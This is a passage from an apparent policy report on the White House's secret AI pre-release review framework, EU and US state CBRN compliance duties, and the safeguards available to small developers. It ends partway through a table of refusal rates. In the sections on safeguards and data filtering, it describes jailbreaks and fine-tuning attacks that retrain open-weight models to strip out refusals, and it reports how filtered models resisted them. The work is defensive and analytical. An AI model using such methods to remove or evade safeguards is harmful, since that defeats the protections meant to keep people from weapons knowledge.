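The framework may have little to do with biology. The executive order provides for a classified process to measure models' advanced cyber capabilities, and the White House's cyber office holds the records. The government has cited the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, among other laws, for keeping those records secret. The phrase "national security risks" is broad enough to include biological weapons, but there is no public evidence that reviewed companies receive biological threat information. Outside developers may be missing a set of rules and a chance to talk to officials, rather than anything that would help them build a biology filter.

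#### The campaign to publish it

Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), the Center for Democracy and Technology and 26 other organisations wrote to President Trump on 9 September, asking the administration to release the framework. The signatories included groups from the left and the right, such as Public Citizen and Americans for Prosperity. Besides making several arguments about public accountability, they wrote that a framework shared only with the largest companies puts smaller and open-source laboratories at a disadvantage and may entrench the largest laboratories' models.

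The competition argument is plausible, but the letter gives no example of a laboratory that lost a customer or delayed a model because of the secrecy. This is not surprising after five weeks, and a small company might not want to criticize the White House in public. The signatories are advocacy groups, not AI developers.

The best argument for secrecy, given by The Next Web, is that a published framework would show adversaries what the government does and does not check. The Next Web adds that the administration had not made this argument publicly and that the coalition does not engage with it. The claim about the coalition is a little unfair, because the coalition accepts in its letter that the government may have legitimate reasons to withhold some portions. The sensible compromise is to publish the procedure and keep the tests secret. Start-ups need to know how long a review takes and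 which office runs it so they can plan a release, and those details would give an attacker almost nothing useful.

Protect Democracy, a non-profit, sued for the framework on 1 September under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets people request federal records (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). The two sides agreed on a narrower request that month, but The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the administration still declined to produce the key documents.

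Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) summarises the government's reply of 30 October. Officials had found 30 records, 60 pages in all, and withheld every page. The framework is a seven-page document dated 31 July, which the government withheld partly on national security grounds. Another seven-page record is a draft executive order. The other 28 are messages, nearly all emails, telling AI laboratories which "trusted partners" may use a model before its release. The government said it had drawn these partners from the companies' confidential customer lists.

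The messages date from 25 June to 17 September, which suggests that the framework, or something like it, was in use. They also show that officials were deciding which customers could have a model early. Early access gives those customers a commercial advantage as well as more time to prepare for the risks. The case for secrecy is stronger for the messages than for the framework, because the messages reveal who buys what from whom.

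As of early December 2026, no court ruling on the refusal and no release of the framework had been publicly reported. Developers that were not at the August meeting still had to rely on news reports to learn what the government expected.

### Does leaving out open models burden or spare their developers?

In the short run, the exclusion mostly spares open-weight developers. They don't have to wait up to 30 days, lock their staff out of a new model or keep detailed access logs. The best open-weight model was about 93 days behind the closed models on 3 December, so the gap would shrink by about a third if every closed release waited an extra 30 days and open ones did not. Nolan reports that some people think the exclusion could help companies that are trying to catch up.

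The exclusion also has disadvantages. Some of the people Nolan describes worry that customers will prefer closed models that look "government-approved". A hospital or bank with a cautious legal department might, even though outsiders can't tell what the approval means. Open-weight companies are also unsure whether they could submit a model. If they can't, they lose the chance to hear about a serious problem while they can still withhold the weights.

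The exclusion also gives open-weight developers limited legal protection. Under it, the framework does not restrict open models after release, but the government did not need the framework to take Anthropic's models off the market in June. Open-weight developers can't assume that they would be left alone if one of their models alarmed officials before release.

The exclusion is hard to defend on safety grounds. Review before release matters more for an open-weight model than for a closed one, because nobody can recall downloaded copies. Letting open-weight developers volunteer for review would fix much of the problem without forcing anyone to delay a release. The exclusion also covers Chinese open-weight models, which worry the US government most, although their developers would be unlikely to give it unreleased models even if they were eligible.

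Small companies with closed models near the frontier probably have the strongest complaint. The framework, which excludes open models, may cover theirs, but its key terms are undefined. Those that officials didn't invite in August don't know what a review involves or whether to ask for one. Semafor reported industry concerns that such companies might not volunteer because they know too little about the framework. The government would then not see their models early, and the companies would miss whatever its experts could have told them.

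## What the law requires of developers and whether compliance takes restricted information

The White House framework is voluntary, so a developer that has never seen it doesn't break the law by not following it. The binding duties on CBRN risk come mainly from the EU AI Act, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. Most small developers have no CBRN duties under these laws, because the duties apply only to very large models. The few small developers that the laws cover can comply using public material and hired experts, although restricted information would help them do some of the work better.

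### How the thresholds work

All three laws measure a model by its training compute, the number of arithmetic operations it took to train. A common rule of thumb is:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 8.3 trillion tokens (word fragments) would take about 5×10^24 operations. If a chip performs 4×10^14 useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour, the run would cost about $7 million. Failed runs and experiments would add to that cost. The table uses the same assumptions.

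| | EU AI Act | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 | Since January 2026 | From January 2027 |
| Training compute | Over 10^25 operations | Over 10^26 | Over 10^26 |
| Rough cost of a run that size | $14 million | $140 million | $140 million |
| Revenue | No minimum | Over $500 million for the heaviest duties | Over $500 million for the heaviest duties |
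| Open-weight models | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Relief for small firms | Shorter reports, simpler management structure | No risk framework | No risk framework |

### The EU AI Act and its Code of Practice

The AI Act applies to any provider that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market, even if the provider is based outside the EU and gives the model away (amended text in Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). It does not cover models developed solely for scientific research. Its CBRN duties apply only to models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations has systemic risk, though the provider can contest this. The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold if its capabilities are comparable to those of the most advanced models.

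The EU AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. It states these duties in a few lines, and the detail is in the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary Code of Practice released on 10 July 2025. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called the chapter the clearest account so far of how the EU expects developers to test and secure their models.

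A company that doesn't sign the Code has to show the Commission "alternative adequate means of compliance". The Code still informs how the Commission assesses those alternatives, according to GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*. Signing the Code doesn't guarantee compliance. Only a harmonised European standard creates a legal presumption of compliance, and the Commission had not requested one for general-purpose models by October 2026, according to the updated version of European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025).

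Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their sale and impose fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, as Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. The higher figure is the limit, so a company with a turnover of €30 million could be fined up to €15 million, half its annual turnover, even though 3% would be only €900,000. The Commission must keep fines proportionate, but the risk to a small company isn't trivial.

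The Act exempts open-source models from some documentation duties, but not those with systemic risk. Developers that adapt someone else's open model usually avoid the provider's duties. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies a model takes on those duties only if the modification uses more than about a third of the original training compute, or about 10^25 operations for a model trained with 3×10^25.

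The Code relaxes some requirements for small and medium-sized enterprises (fewer than 250 staff, and either turnover of up to €50 million or a balance sheet of up to €43 million) and "small mid-caps" (fewer than 750 staff, with turnover of up to €150 million or a balance sheet of up to €129 million). These firms may write less detailed reports and make one board member responsible for overseeing systemic risk, instead of a committee. They may also ask the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, for help with external testing, though the Code says only that the Office "may provide" it. The Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff just before enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026), and the experts who chaired the drafting of the safety chapter had wanted its safety unit to grow to 100.

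### California and New York

SB 53 covers "frontier developers", which have trained or begun to train a model using more than 10^26 operations. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains that most of the law's requirements apply to "large frontier developers", whose annual revenue exceeds $500 million.

A frontier developer of any size must publish a transparency report with each new model. Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), a law firm, lists contents such as the release date, supported languages, intended uses and restrictions. None of these items requires knowledge of weapons. Frontier developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state. Only large frontier developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, follow it and report the results of their risk assessments.

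The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (SB 53, 2025) defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in damage. The definition includes expert-level help with a CBRN weapon but excludes risks from information that people can already get in much the same form without an AI model. This exclusion matters in biology because so much of the science is published.

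New York's law is similar. Its first version set a minimum training cost of $100 million as well as a compute threshold, but the final version copies California's definition of a covered model, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The law firm Davis Polk describes two tiers of duties, with the most significant falling on large frontier developers. These details could still change, because New York's financial regulator will have broad power to write rules under the Act, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

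California's SB 53 counts the original training run together with any later fine-tuning, so a small company could arguably become a frontier developer by fine-tuning an open-weight model trained with more than 10^26 operations. If so, it would have to produce the transparency report and the incident reports, but not a risk framework.

### What each task takes

| Task | Who owes it | Is public material enough? | Would restricted knowledge help? |
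|---|---|---|---|
| Write a risk framework | EU systemic-risk providers, large frontier developers in the two states | Yes | Hardly |
| Identify risks | The same | Yes | Somewhat |
| Set thresholds | The same | Yes | Somewhat |
| Evaluate the model | The same | Mostly, with hired experts | Yes |
| Put safeguards in place | The same | Probably, but least certain for open weights | Yes |
| Report incidents | EU systemic-risk providers, all frontier developers in the two states | Yes | Hardly |

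Preparing the framework is mostly a writing task. METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has released a public-domain template for the EU version, with sample wording that any company may copy. The Future of Life Institute (2025), an advocacy group, has compared the published frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI with the measures in the Code, so a newcomer can see how these companies approached the same requirements.

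The Code requires every signatory to assess CBRN risk, so signatories do not have to identify it themselves. Each signatory must then write scenarios of how its model might contribute to an attack or an accident. The Code suggests web searches, literature reviews and interviews with experts as sources. An insider's threat model might produce more realistic scenarios, but the Code does not require one.

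Signatories must define measurable capability levels, including at least one that the model has not reached. The Frontier Model Forum's public brief on biosafety thresholds gives six examples they can adapt. Signatories must also estimate when they will reach the next level, and the Code allows them to use forecasts made with other providers. Forum members probably find joint forecasts easier to arrange, but a developer can meet the requirement with its own estimate.

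#### Evaluation

A small developer is most likely to struggle with evaluation. The Code requires a team that knows both AI testing and the subject, and gives a relevant PhD or three years' work in the field as examples of suitable qualifications. Under the Code, 20 business days is long enough for most evaluations. The developer must also bring in independent external evaluators. If it searches properly and finds nobody qualified, it can go ahead without them, but must allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

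A company that hires SecureBio or a similar firm can therefore meet much of this requirement without seeing anyone's confidential data. The Code also accommodates nuclear secrecy by including "proxy evaluations for classified materials" in its list of evaluation methods. A proxy evaluation uses harmless questions that require the same kind of skill as the secret ones. Developers can write these questions without a security clearance, though someone who knows the secrets could better judge whether they are good substitutes.

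#### Safeguards

The Code requires safeguards that are "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", and it mentions jailbreaks and fine-tuning attacks, in which someone retrains a model to remove its refusals. The developer must consider how it will release the model. The requirement is much harder for an open-weight developer to meet, because anyone can retrain a downloaded copy. If the remaining risk is unacceptable, the developer must not put the model on the market.

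Confidential warnings from Forum members could help a developer find a weakness before release. But if an open-weight developer fails this requirement, the reason will usually be how it distributes the model, and membership would not change that.

Large frontier developers have more freedom under the state laws, which require them to describe and follow their own approach to mitigation. SB 53 also requires them to explain how they incorporate "industry-consensus best practices". The Forum publishes much of what its members agree on. If it didn't, a large outsider such as Nvidia might have trouble writing this explanation. Companies with less than $500 million in revenue don't have to write one.

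#### Incident reports

A developer reports what it knows about its own model. Under the Code, it must submit its first report within a set number of days of learning that its model was directly or indirectly involved in an incident: 2 for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death and 15 for serious harm to someone's health. California generally allows 15 days for a critical safety incident, and New York will allow 72 hours.

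An open-weight developer can't search the logs of downloaded copies, so it will often learn of an incident from the police, the press or a user. The Code partly allows for this, since developers need only provide information to the best of their knowledge, and the sources it lists for them to check include media reports and social media posts.

### Could a secret "state of the art" raise the bar?

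The Code requires "at least state-of-the-art" methods for evaluating a model, analysing its risks and testing its safeguards. It defines the state of the art as "the forefront of relevant research, governance, and technology that goes beyond best practice". Best practice is the method "accepted amongst providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk" as the best at the time. Neither definition requires a method to be public.

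If most of these providers belong to the Forum and privately agree on a better way to test biology filters, their method becomes best practice under a literal reading of the Code, and the state of the art lies somewhere beyond it. An outside developer could then miss a legal standard it had no way to see. Refusing to sign the Code wouldn't remove the problem, because the Act itself requires evaluation tools that reflect the state of the art.

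The developer could point out that the Code allows a less advanced method if that method can conclusively rule out systemic risk. This may work for a model that is plainly weak at biology, but it won't help much for models near the frontier.

EU case law also offers some support. Under the EU's 1985 product liability rules, a manufacturer could escape liability if no one could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. In 1997 the Court of Justice held that such knowledge counted only if it had been accessible when the product went on sale. The case concerned a different law, so it doesn't settle what the Code means, but a court would probably be reluctant to punish a company for not using a method that its competitors kept secret.

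The Code's other provisions fit this reading. A signatory must update its risk report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that new evaluation methods have undermined its assessment, and it has no such grounds if those methods are secret. It must also be able to justify its choice of methods to the AI Office, which a small developer could do by citing published research and an external evaluator's opinion.

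In practice, providers don't yet have a common standard to meet. GovAI found that the rules give them considerable discretion over how they evaluate biological risk, and that differences in methods, baselines and reporting make their results hard to compare. For now, this discretion protects developers outside the Frontier Model Forum as well as its members.

Public information may not always be enough for compliance. Martino Lena argues in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (2026) that providers' own criteria and internal know-how still partly define compliance. Signatories give the AI Office reports that include how they ran and scored their evaluations, unredacted except where national security law requires redactions. As officials read more of these reports, they may come to expect methods that the largest companies use, but confidentiality rules would limit what they could tell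 a small developer about where it fell short.

The Office could avoid this by publishing general guidance without revealing whose report prompted it. For example, it could say that a biology evaluation should now include tasks performed with software tools. A harmonised standard would go further, because companies could read what the law expected of them. Unfair enforcement is a risk, but no published decision has yet shown it happening. An outsider is more likely to be harmed by having weaker tests than by being fined for not using secret ones.

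### Does the reference-model relief favour insiders?

The Code lightens some duties for the developer of a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The developer can skip external evaluations, public summaries and six-monthly report updates, and doesn't have to give independent evaluators free access after release. The developer must still carry out its own risk assessment.

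The reference model must either have been on the market before the Code came out in July 2025 or have gone through the Code's full risk process. The developer also needs "sufficient visibility into the model's characteristics", such as its architecture, capabilities and safeguards. The Code assumes a developer has this visibility for its own models, and for any model about which it has all the information needed for a full risk assessment, "including the model parameters". The new model must score no higher than the reference on tests of general and CBRN-related abilities, apart from minor increases that don't materially add to the risk. It must also not create materially different ways for harm to occur.

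An outside developer can't meet the visibility requirement for a closed model such as Claude, so it can't use one as its reference. Other Forum members can't use Claude either, unless Anthropic gives them far more than the information-sharing agreement is known to cover. A company would be very unlikely to give its parameters to five competitors. Joining the Forum would therefore not make a developer eligible for this relief.

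The relief favours established companies. Anthropic can compare a smaller new model with a larger one it released earlier, but a start-up releasing its first model has no earlier model of its own to use. This advantage comes from having released models before rather than from Forum membership, since Mistral has it too and is not a member.

Open-weight models offer newcomers a partial substitute. Anyone can examine Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in July 2024 after training it with about 3.8×10^25 operations. The parameters don't reveal everything about the training data, so a newcomer would have to argue that it knew enough and leave a wide margin for error. Improved training methods are a bigger obstacle, because a model trained in late 2026 with similar compute would probably outscore Llama 3.1 and so fail the comparison. A newer open-weight model would be more useful, but only if its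 developer had completed the Code's process and the AI Office had received its report.

### Two invented developers

One developer in this example runs a closed model trained with 5×10^24 operations and has $40 million in annual revenue. The other, which has 120 employees and a turnover of €30 million, has trained a model with 3×10^25 operations and plans to release the weights. Both offer their models commercially in the EU, California and New York.

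| Duty | Closed laboratory, 5×10^24 | Open-weight developer, 3×10^25 |
|---|---|---|
| EU documentation and copyright duties | Yes | Yes |
| EU duties on CBRN and other systemic risks | No, unless the Commission designates the model | Yes, unless it successfully contests the presumption |
| SB 53 | No, at one-twentieth of the threshold | No, at less than a third of the threshold |
| RAISE Act, from January 2027 | No, for the same reason | No, for the same reason |

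The closed laboratory has to document its model, give information to companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. None of the three laws requires it to run a biological evaluation. Its revenue makes no difference because it doesn't reach the compute threshold in either state. It might still want restricted information to build a good safeguard, but it doesn't need any to comply.

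The laboratory could soon cross the EU threshold if its next model used slightly more than twice as much compute, at a cost of about $14 million. To reach the states' threshold, it would need a training run costing about $140 million, or three and a half times its annual revenue.

The open-weight developer must do much more. It must notify the Commission that its model has crossed the threshold. If it signs the Code, it must also complete a framework at least two weeks before release, assess CBRN risk, hire external evaluators and give the AI Office a report. Because it is a small enterprise, it can include less detail in the report. The Office may also let it deliver the full report up to 15 business days late if it supplies an interim version explaining why the risk is acceptable.

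Publishing a model's weights lightens two of the Code's duties. The Code accepts publication as a way of giving independent evaluators access, though they may also need a version with fewer safeguards. Security duties end once the weights are public, and they don't apply to a model that is less capable than one already available for download. That exemption quite likely applies here, given how strong the leading open-weight models have become.

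The developer's hardest duty is to show that its safeguards can withstand people who retrain the model. Restricted warnings and labelled examples might improve its tests and training data, but none of its legal duties requires a document that only Forum members have. Without access to the Forum, it can still commission an evaluation, publish its limitations and decide not to release the weights.

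### How many small developers this affects

The chairs of the safety chapter assumed when drafting it that the EU's systemic-risk duties would apply to about 5 to 15 providers. If those include all six Forum members, at most nine are outsiders, and some of those are probably large companies such as xAI. On this estimate, secrecy could prevent only a handful of small developers from complying in Europe. In California and New York, it could prevent practically none, because companies with less than $500 million in revenue aren't subject to the duties for which restricted knowledge would be useful.

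The European number will probably grow. The chairs warned in 2025 that hundreds of models could exceed 10^25 operations within a few years, and a well-funded start-up can already afford a $14 million training run. They urged the Commission to raise the threshold, add measures of capability or make the presumption easier to contest. Raising the threshold would spare small developers much of the compliance work, but their models would be just as capable in biology and could still need good safeguards that the law no longer required.

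## What an outside developer can obtain to build biological safeguards

To build good biological safeguards, the 120-person open-weight developer in the previous example has to choose a threat model, evaluate its model, filter the training data, train refusals, add classifiers and monitoring, and decide on release. Published work and specialists who serve non-members cover most of this. How much the remaining gaps matter depends on whether the developer hosts the model or lets people download it.

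*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of safeguards, describes monitoring as an ongoing defence only for models that stay under the developer's control. In *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, Thinking Machines, a company outside the Forum, explains how it decided to release its Inkling models. It concludes that refusals can't be a durable safeguard for open weights either, because users can retrain the model until it stops refusing.

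The jailbreak collections that Forum members exchange are most useful to a company with a hosted service. Giving a model knowledge it never had is harder than bypassing its safeguards, so an open-weight developer should worry most about its training data.

### Choosing a threat model

An outside developer can start with the Forum's public briefs. *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models* (Ackerman, Behlendorf and colleagues, 2025) offers a more detailed structure, though it so far covers only bacteria. It divides an attack into categories, elements and tasks, then lists questions an attacker might ask about each task and prompts for putting those questions to a model.

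This arrangement can reveal a danger that an overall score would hide. A model might answer only 25% of a question set correctly, but those answers together might explain how to complete one dangerous task. Ackerman and colleagues also argue that earlier tests neglected low-skilled attackers, who are more likely to try and have more to gain from a model's help.

A developer can also pay for advice. Nemesys Insights, the firm behind much of this framework, helped Reflection AI design a human trial. Only the most detailed threat models and intelligence about real groups seem to stay in closed channels. Without them, a small developer will probably test for some unimportant skills and miss more important ones. A few weeks with a good consultant would reduce that risk but not remove it.

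### Evaluating the model

The public tests are convenient but weak. WMDP-Bio, the best known, has 1,273 multiple-choice questions on knowledge related to biological weapons but fairly harmless in itself. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) found that always picking the longest answer scores 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing.

Better tests are available on request. SecureBio gives the Virology Capabilities Test free to organisations with a track record in biosecurity or AI safety, subject to export restrictions. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* describes a similar request process for a newer test of whether models refuse the right questions. According to Mueller and Donoughe's *2025 in Review* (2026), SecureBio also has several unpublished tests and licenses evaluations to frontier laboratories.

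Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) shows that a newcomer outside the Forum can get access. The company ran Beam, its first open-weight model, on SecureBio's unpublished knowledge tests as well as the virology test. However, a new company might have no track record to show, and export restrictions could stop a Chinese one.

| Test | Subject | Questions used | Human expert reference | Beam |
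|---|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | Routine laboratory knowledge | 200 | 33% | 48.5% |
| World-Class Biology | Advanced research problems | 96 | 14% | 37.9% |
| Virology Capabilities Test, text only | Practical virology | 107 | 21.1% | 52% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | Laboratory work with human pathogens | 100 | 31% | 61% |

Beam had the highest score of 13 open-weight models on the human pathogen test, though the top five were within one percentage point. All 13 beat the expert reference. Answering questions is not laboratory work, so this result is less alarming than it sounds, but it does mean the subject deserves a serious evaluation.

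Reflection AI also ran a small trial in which twenty people without a scientific education had five hours to write a plan for a dangerous laboratory task. Ten used Beam and ten used Moonshot's Kimi K3. An expert marked the plans against 14 criteria. The Beam group averaged 0.4 points and the Kimi group averaged 6.6. However, nine of the ten Beam users and eight of the ten Kimi users scored zero, and one person earned about 85% of the Kimi group's points.

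Reflection AI concluded only that neither model gives novices material uplift. Even that slightly overstates the evidence, because no group worked without AI and nobody tried the plans in a laboratory. But a medium-sized company can afford this kind of trial, unlike an eight-week laboratory trial with 153 people.

#### Independent evaluators

A developer can hire outsiders to do some of this work. SecureBio asks some companies to cover the costs of an assessment and takes no money from others. It discloses the funding in its public reports, keeps control of its methods and refuses payment that depends on the results. Thinking Machines gave four outside organisations early access to Inkling. One of them, FAR.AI, tested it for CBRN and cyber risks.

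A developer that wants both a biology assessment and thorough adversarial testing of its safeguards may need two contractors. In a report on OpenAI models, SecureBio said it had not systematically tested how well the models' safeguards resisted jailbreaks.

#### Government testers

Governments offer less help with biology. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), by CAISI and the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), covers a model that Moonshot had launched but whose weights it had not yet released. UK AISI has also published cyber results for two other Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. CAISI's evaluation of Moonshot's earlier Kimi K2 Thinking covered cyber skills, software engineering, scientific knowledge and mathematics, but did not list biological safeguards.

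These evaluations don't show that a small developer can get a biology test on request. Governments are paying for biological tests. SecureBio has a research contract with CAISI and a share in a contract to supply evaluations to the EU AI Office, but neither body has announced that developers will be able to use the tests.

The evaluations that seem to remain closed are those that large laboratories commission for themselves and those that depend on classified knowledge. A developer whose model is well behind the frontier loses little without them, because many are meant to detect whether a model can help experts or help with entirely new threats. A developer near the frontier that lacked them would be less certain about its model at the stage where a mistake could do the most harm.

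### Filtering the training data

The most promising safeguard for a downloadable model, keeping dangerous biology out of its training data, is also one of the best documented. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues at UK AISI, the University of Oxford and EleutherAI (a non-profit AI research group) tested whether a model trained without this material could be taught it later.

#### How the filter works

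The filter had two stages. First, a language model extracted key terms from 24,453 scientific papers on biology with possible weapons uses, and a simple program searched the new model's training data for those terms. About 92% of documents contained too few of them to need a closer look. A small classifier, trained on about 198,000 documents, then decided which of the rest to remove. The classifier used 0.83% of the computation needed to train the new model.

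O'Brien and colleagues then trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters and each on 550 billion tokens of text. One model was trained on unfiltered data. The "strong" filter skipped the classifier and removed every document the list of terms flagged, which was 8.42% of documents in the main phase of training and 9.36% in a shorter final phase. The "weak" filter used the classifier in the final phase, which cut the share removed there to 4.96%.

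Since WMDP-Bio is easy to game, the filtered models were tested on two modified versions. The first kept only the 868 questions that other models could not guess from the answer choices alone. The second had 1,076 questions and never showed the model the choices side by side. The filtered models did no better than chance on the second, and their general knowledge and reasoning showed no apparent decline.

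#### What happened under attack

O'Brien and colleagues then tried to restore the missing knowledge by retraining the models on the kind of papers the filter was meant to remove. The filtered models substantially resisted this retraining for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. Previous safeguards, which developers add after the main training, usually failed within a few hundred steps.

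One of those earlier methods, circuit-breaking, scrambles a model's internal processing of dangerous topics. It quickly stopped working even when O'Brien and colleagues retrained the model on harmless Wikipedia text, while the filtered models still lacked knowledge of those topics. This matters because honest users routinely retrain open-weight models.

Filtering is also cheap. The full run took about a day and a half on 80 chips, which costs less than $6,000 at $2 per chip-hour. Beam's training data, at 23.8 trillion tokens, is about 43 times as large, so filtering it the same way would cost roughly $250,000 if the cost rose in proportion.

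O'Brien and colleagues made their code and trained models public but, as a precaution, did not release the text they had filtered out. A developer can request the papers behind the list of terms through a SecureBio form, if it agrees not to pass them on.

#### Limits

Filtering removes knowledge, but the filtered models could still answer questions when given the relevant passage, as might happen if a model could search the web. Adding circuit-breaking helped with this, though no combination of defences withstood retraining combined with supplied documents.

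The experiment was also small, and its models handled only text, had not been trained as chatbots and were weaker than other open models of their size. Multiple-choice questions about a stand-in for dangerous knowledge can't show how a filtered frontier model would respond to a determined attacker. The filter also removed a lot of harmless science, which might matter to a company that sells to biologists.

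O'Brien and colleagues concede that 300 million tokens is not very much, since anyone who can retrain a model could train it for longer. They expect good data to be the attacker's main difficulty, noting that the WMDP data and tests cost over $200,000 to make. But Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) points out that when a developer leaves virology data out of a model's training, others can still retrain the model on whatever remains online. Nobody has established how much work it would take to make that material as useful as a curated collection.

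#### Later work

It is unclear whether filtering still works in much larger models. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) cites Rathi and Radford's finding that filtering reduced unwanted knowledge more in larger models than in smaller ones. But their largest model had 1.8 billion parameters, while Beam has 501 billion. Thinking Machines warns that a model with strong general reasoning might infer some of what a filter removed.

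*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) removed texts about a subject and also suppressed the subject during training. An attacker then needed over 20 times as much retraining text as after filtering alone to bring a 1-billion-parameter model up to an unfiltered model's level. The subject was medicine in general, which no developer would want to remove, so the method still has to be shown to work on a narrow set of dangerous topics. The code is public.

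More precise filters would reduce the loss of useful science. *Bergson* (2026) presents a free tool that traces a model's knowledge to individual words in its training data. In a test on a *Deep Ignorance* model, removing the words it identified set back the model's learning of the biology stand-in material about 21 times as much as removing random words.

Some developers of specialised biological models already filter their training data. The training data for Evo 2, a genome model, excludes viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms, and the data for ESM3-open excludes many viral proteins.

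#### The missing topic lists

As far as is publicly known, some of the most useful filtering material has gone only to large laboratories. Mueller and Donoughe report that in 2025 SecureBio gave frontier laboratories training datasets and lists of dangerous biological topics, which were used directly in designing several models. SecureBio has since published a general classification of such topics. A small developer could build a filter from that classification and the *Deep Ignorance* code, but it would probably remove more harmless material and miss more dangerous material than a filter built with SecureBio's datasets and lists.

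This gap could matter a lot to an open-weight developer, but the Forum may not be responsible for it. SecureBio decides who receives its lists, and it also works with companies outside the Forum. A small developer should ask SecureBio for access before assuming it will refuse.

### Training refusals

A developer needs to know which questions its model should refuse. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) sorts biology topics into three groups: a narrow set that could contribute to a catastrophe, a wider set that verified scientists may need, and ordinary biology that models should always discuss. Its test has 398 prompts that a model should refuse when they come from the general public and 144 that it should answer. Anyone can read the classification, and developers can request the prompts.

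Reflection AI has published much of its training method. The company taught a separate model when to refuse by training it on harmful requests, attempted jailbreaks and harmless questions that look dangerous, then transferred that behaviour to its model Beam. Beam refused 64.6% of the BioTIER prompts it should have refused and answered 97.2% of those it should have answered. Among 13 open-weight models, it ranked second on the dangerous prompts and last, by a small margin, on the harmless ones.

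When Reflection AI increased the size of the refusal-trained model from 100 billion to 501 billion parameters in an early experiment, wrongful refusals fell by almost half, with only a small loss in refusals of harmful requests. A small developer that can't afford a large model may have to accept either more wrongful refusals of biologists' requests or more dangerous answers.

The Forum's unpublished resources on biology prompts would help an outside developer improve biological safeguards. The improvement could last in a hosted model, but in a downloadable one it would protect against casual misuse and not against someone willing to retrain the model.

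### Adding classifiers and monitoring

OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* presents a free classifier that applies a developer's own written policy. OpenAI recommends it for developers that lack enough labelled examples to train a classifier for each risk, as most small companies do. It suits cases where careful, explained decisions matter more than speed. A developer could write a biology policy from the BioTIER classification and soon have a first filter running.

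The filter would still make mistakes, and finding them takes test conversations, feedback from real use and skilled attackers. Forum members can compare what they find. A small hosted service can hire red-teamers, as Reflection AI did, but they will find only some of what several large companies see every day. This is probably the most serious gap for a hosted service. The nuclear classifier that Anthropic built with the NNSA is part of the same gap.

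An open-weight developer can publish a classifier alongside its model, and a hospital or university might well run it, but an attacker would not. The developer could protect more users by hosting the model and letting customers retrain it on the company's servers. Thinking Machines sells such a service, called Tinker, and notes that the provider can monitor how customers use it and cut off access. Once the same weights are public, however, anyone who wants to avoid the monitoring can download them.

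### Deciding on release

Several developers have published their reasons for releasing weights. Thinking Machines retrained versions of Inkling to comply with harmful requests and tested what those versions could do. This is the right test because attackers won't use a version that refuses. The retrained versions offered no new uplift on CBRN or cyber tasks compared with existing open-weight models.

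MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, rejects the common argument that reviewing open models is pointless because downloaders can strip out the safeguards. Testing the model without its safeguards would still give a government or the developer useful information.

Thinking Machines also favours releasing models in stages, from limited access through monitored public access to open weights. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) similarly proposes that developers open their models only as far as they have shown to be safe. A small company can copy these approaches without anyone's permission, though it has to pay for hosting during the early stages.

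The published decisions compare a new model's risk with that of models already available, a moving baseline that can make each new release look less risky. Reflection AI rated Beam's biological risk as "Limited" because the model added nothing material to what comparable open models already offered. Thinking Machines used much the same comparison. So did Meta, a Forum member, in the *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), although it also ran private high-risk tests that outsiders can't repeat. Some Forum members' thresholds have the same weakness.

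Early warnings from Forum members about new capabilities could help correct this, because they would concern what models can do in absolute terms. A missed warning would do the most harm when a model's release can't be undone, which is why *ABC-Bench* (2026), a test of AI agents on biological tasks, recommends particular care with open weights.

### Information, money or will?

Marshall and colleagues tested 52 models from ten developers between April and July 2026, running each prompt ten times on each model. If closed channels were the main obstacle to building safeguards, one would expect members' models to refuse dangerous biology questions and outsiders' models not to. The table shows how often some of the models refused the prompts they should have refused.

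| Model | Developer in the Forum? | Open weights? | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Yes | No | 96.4% |
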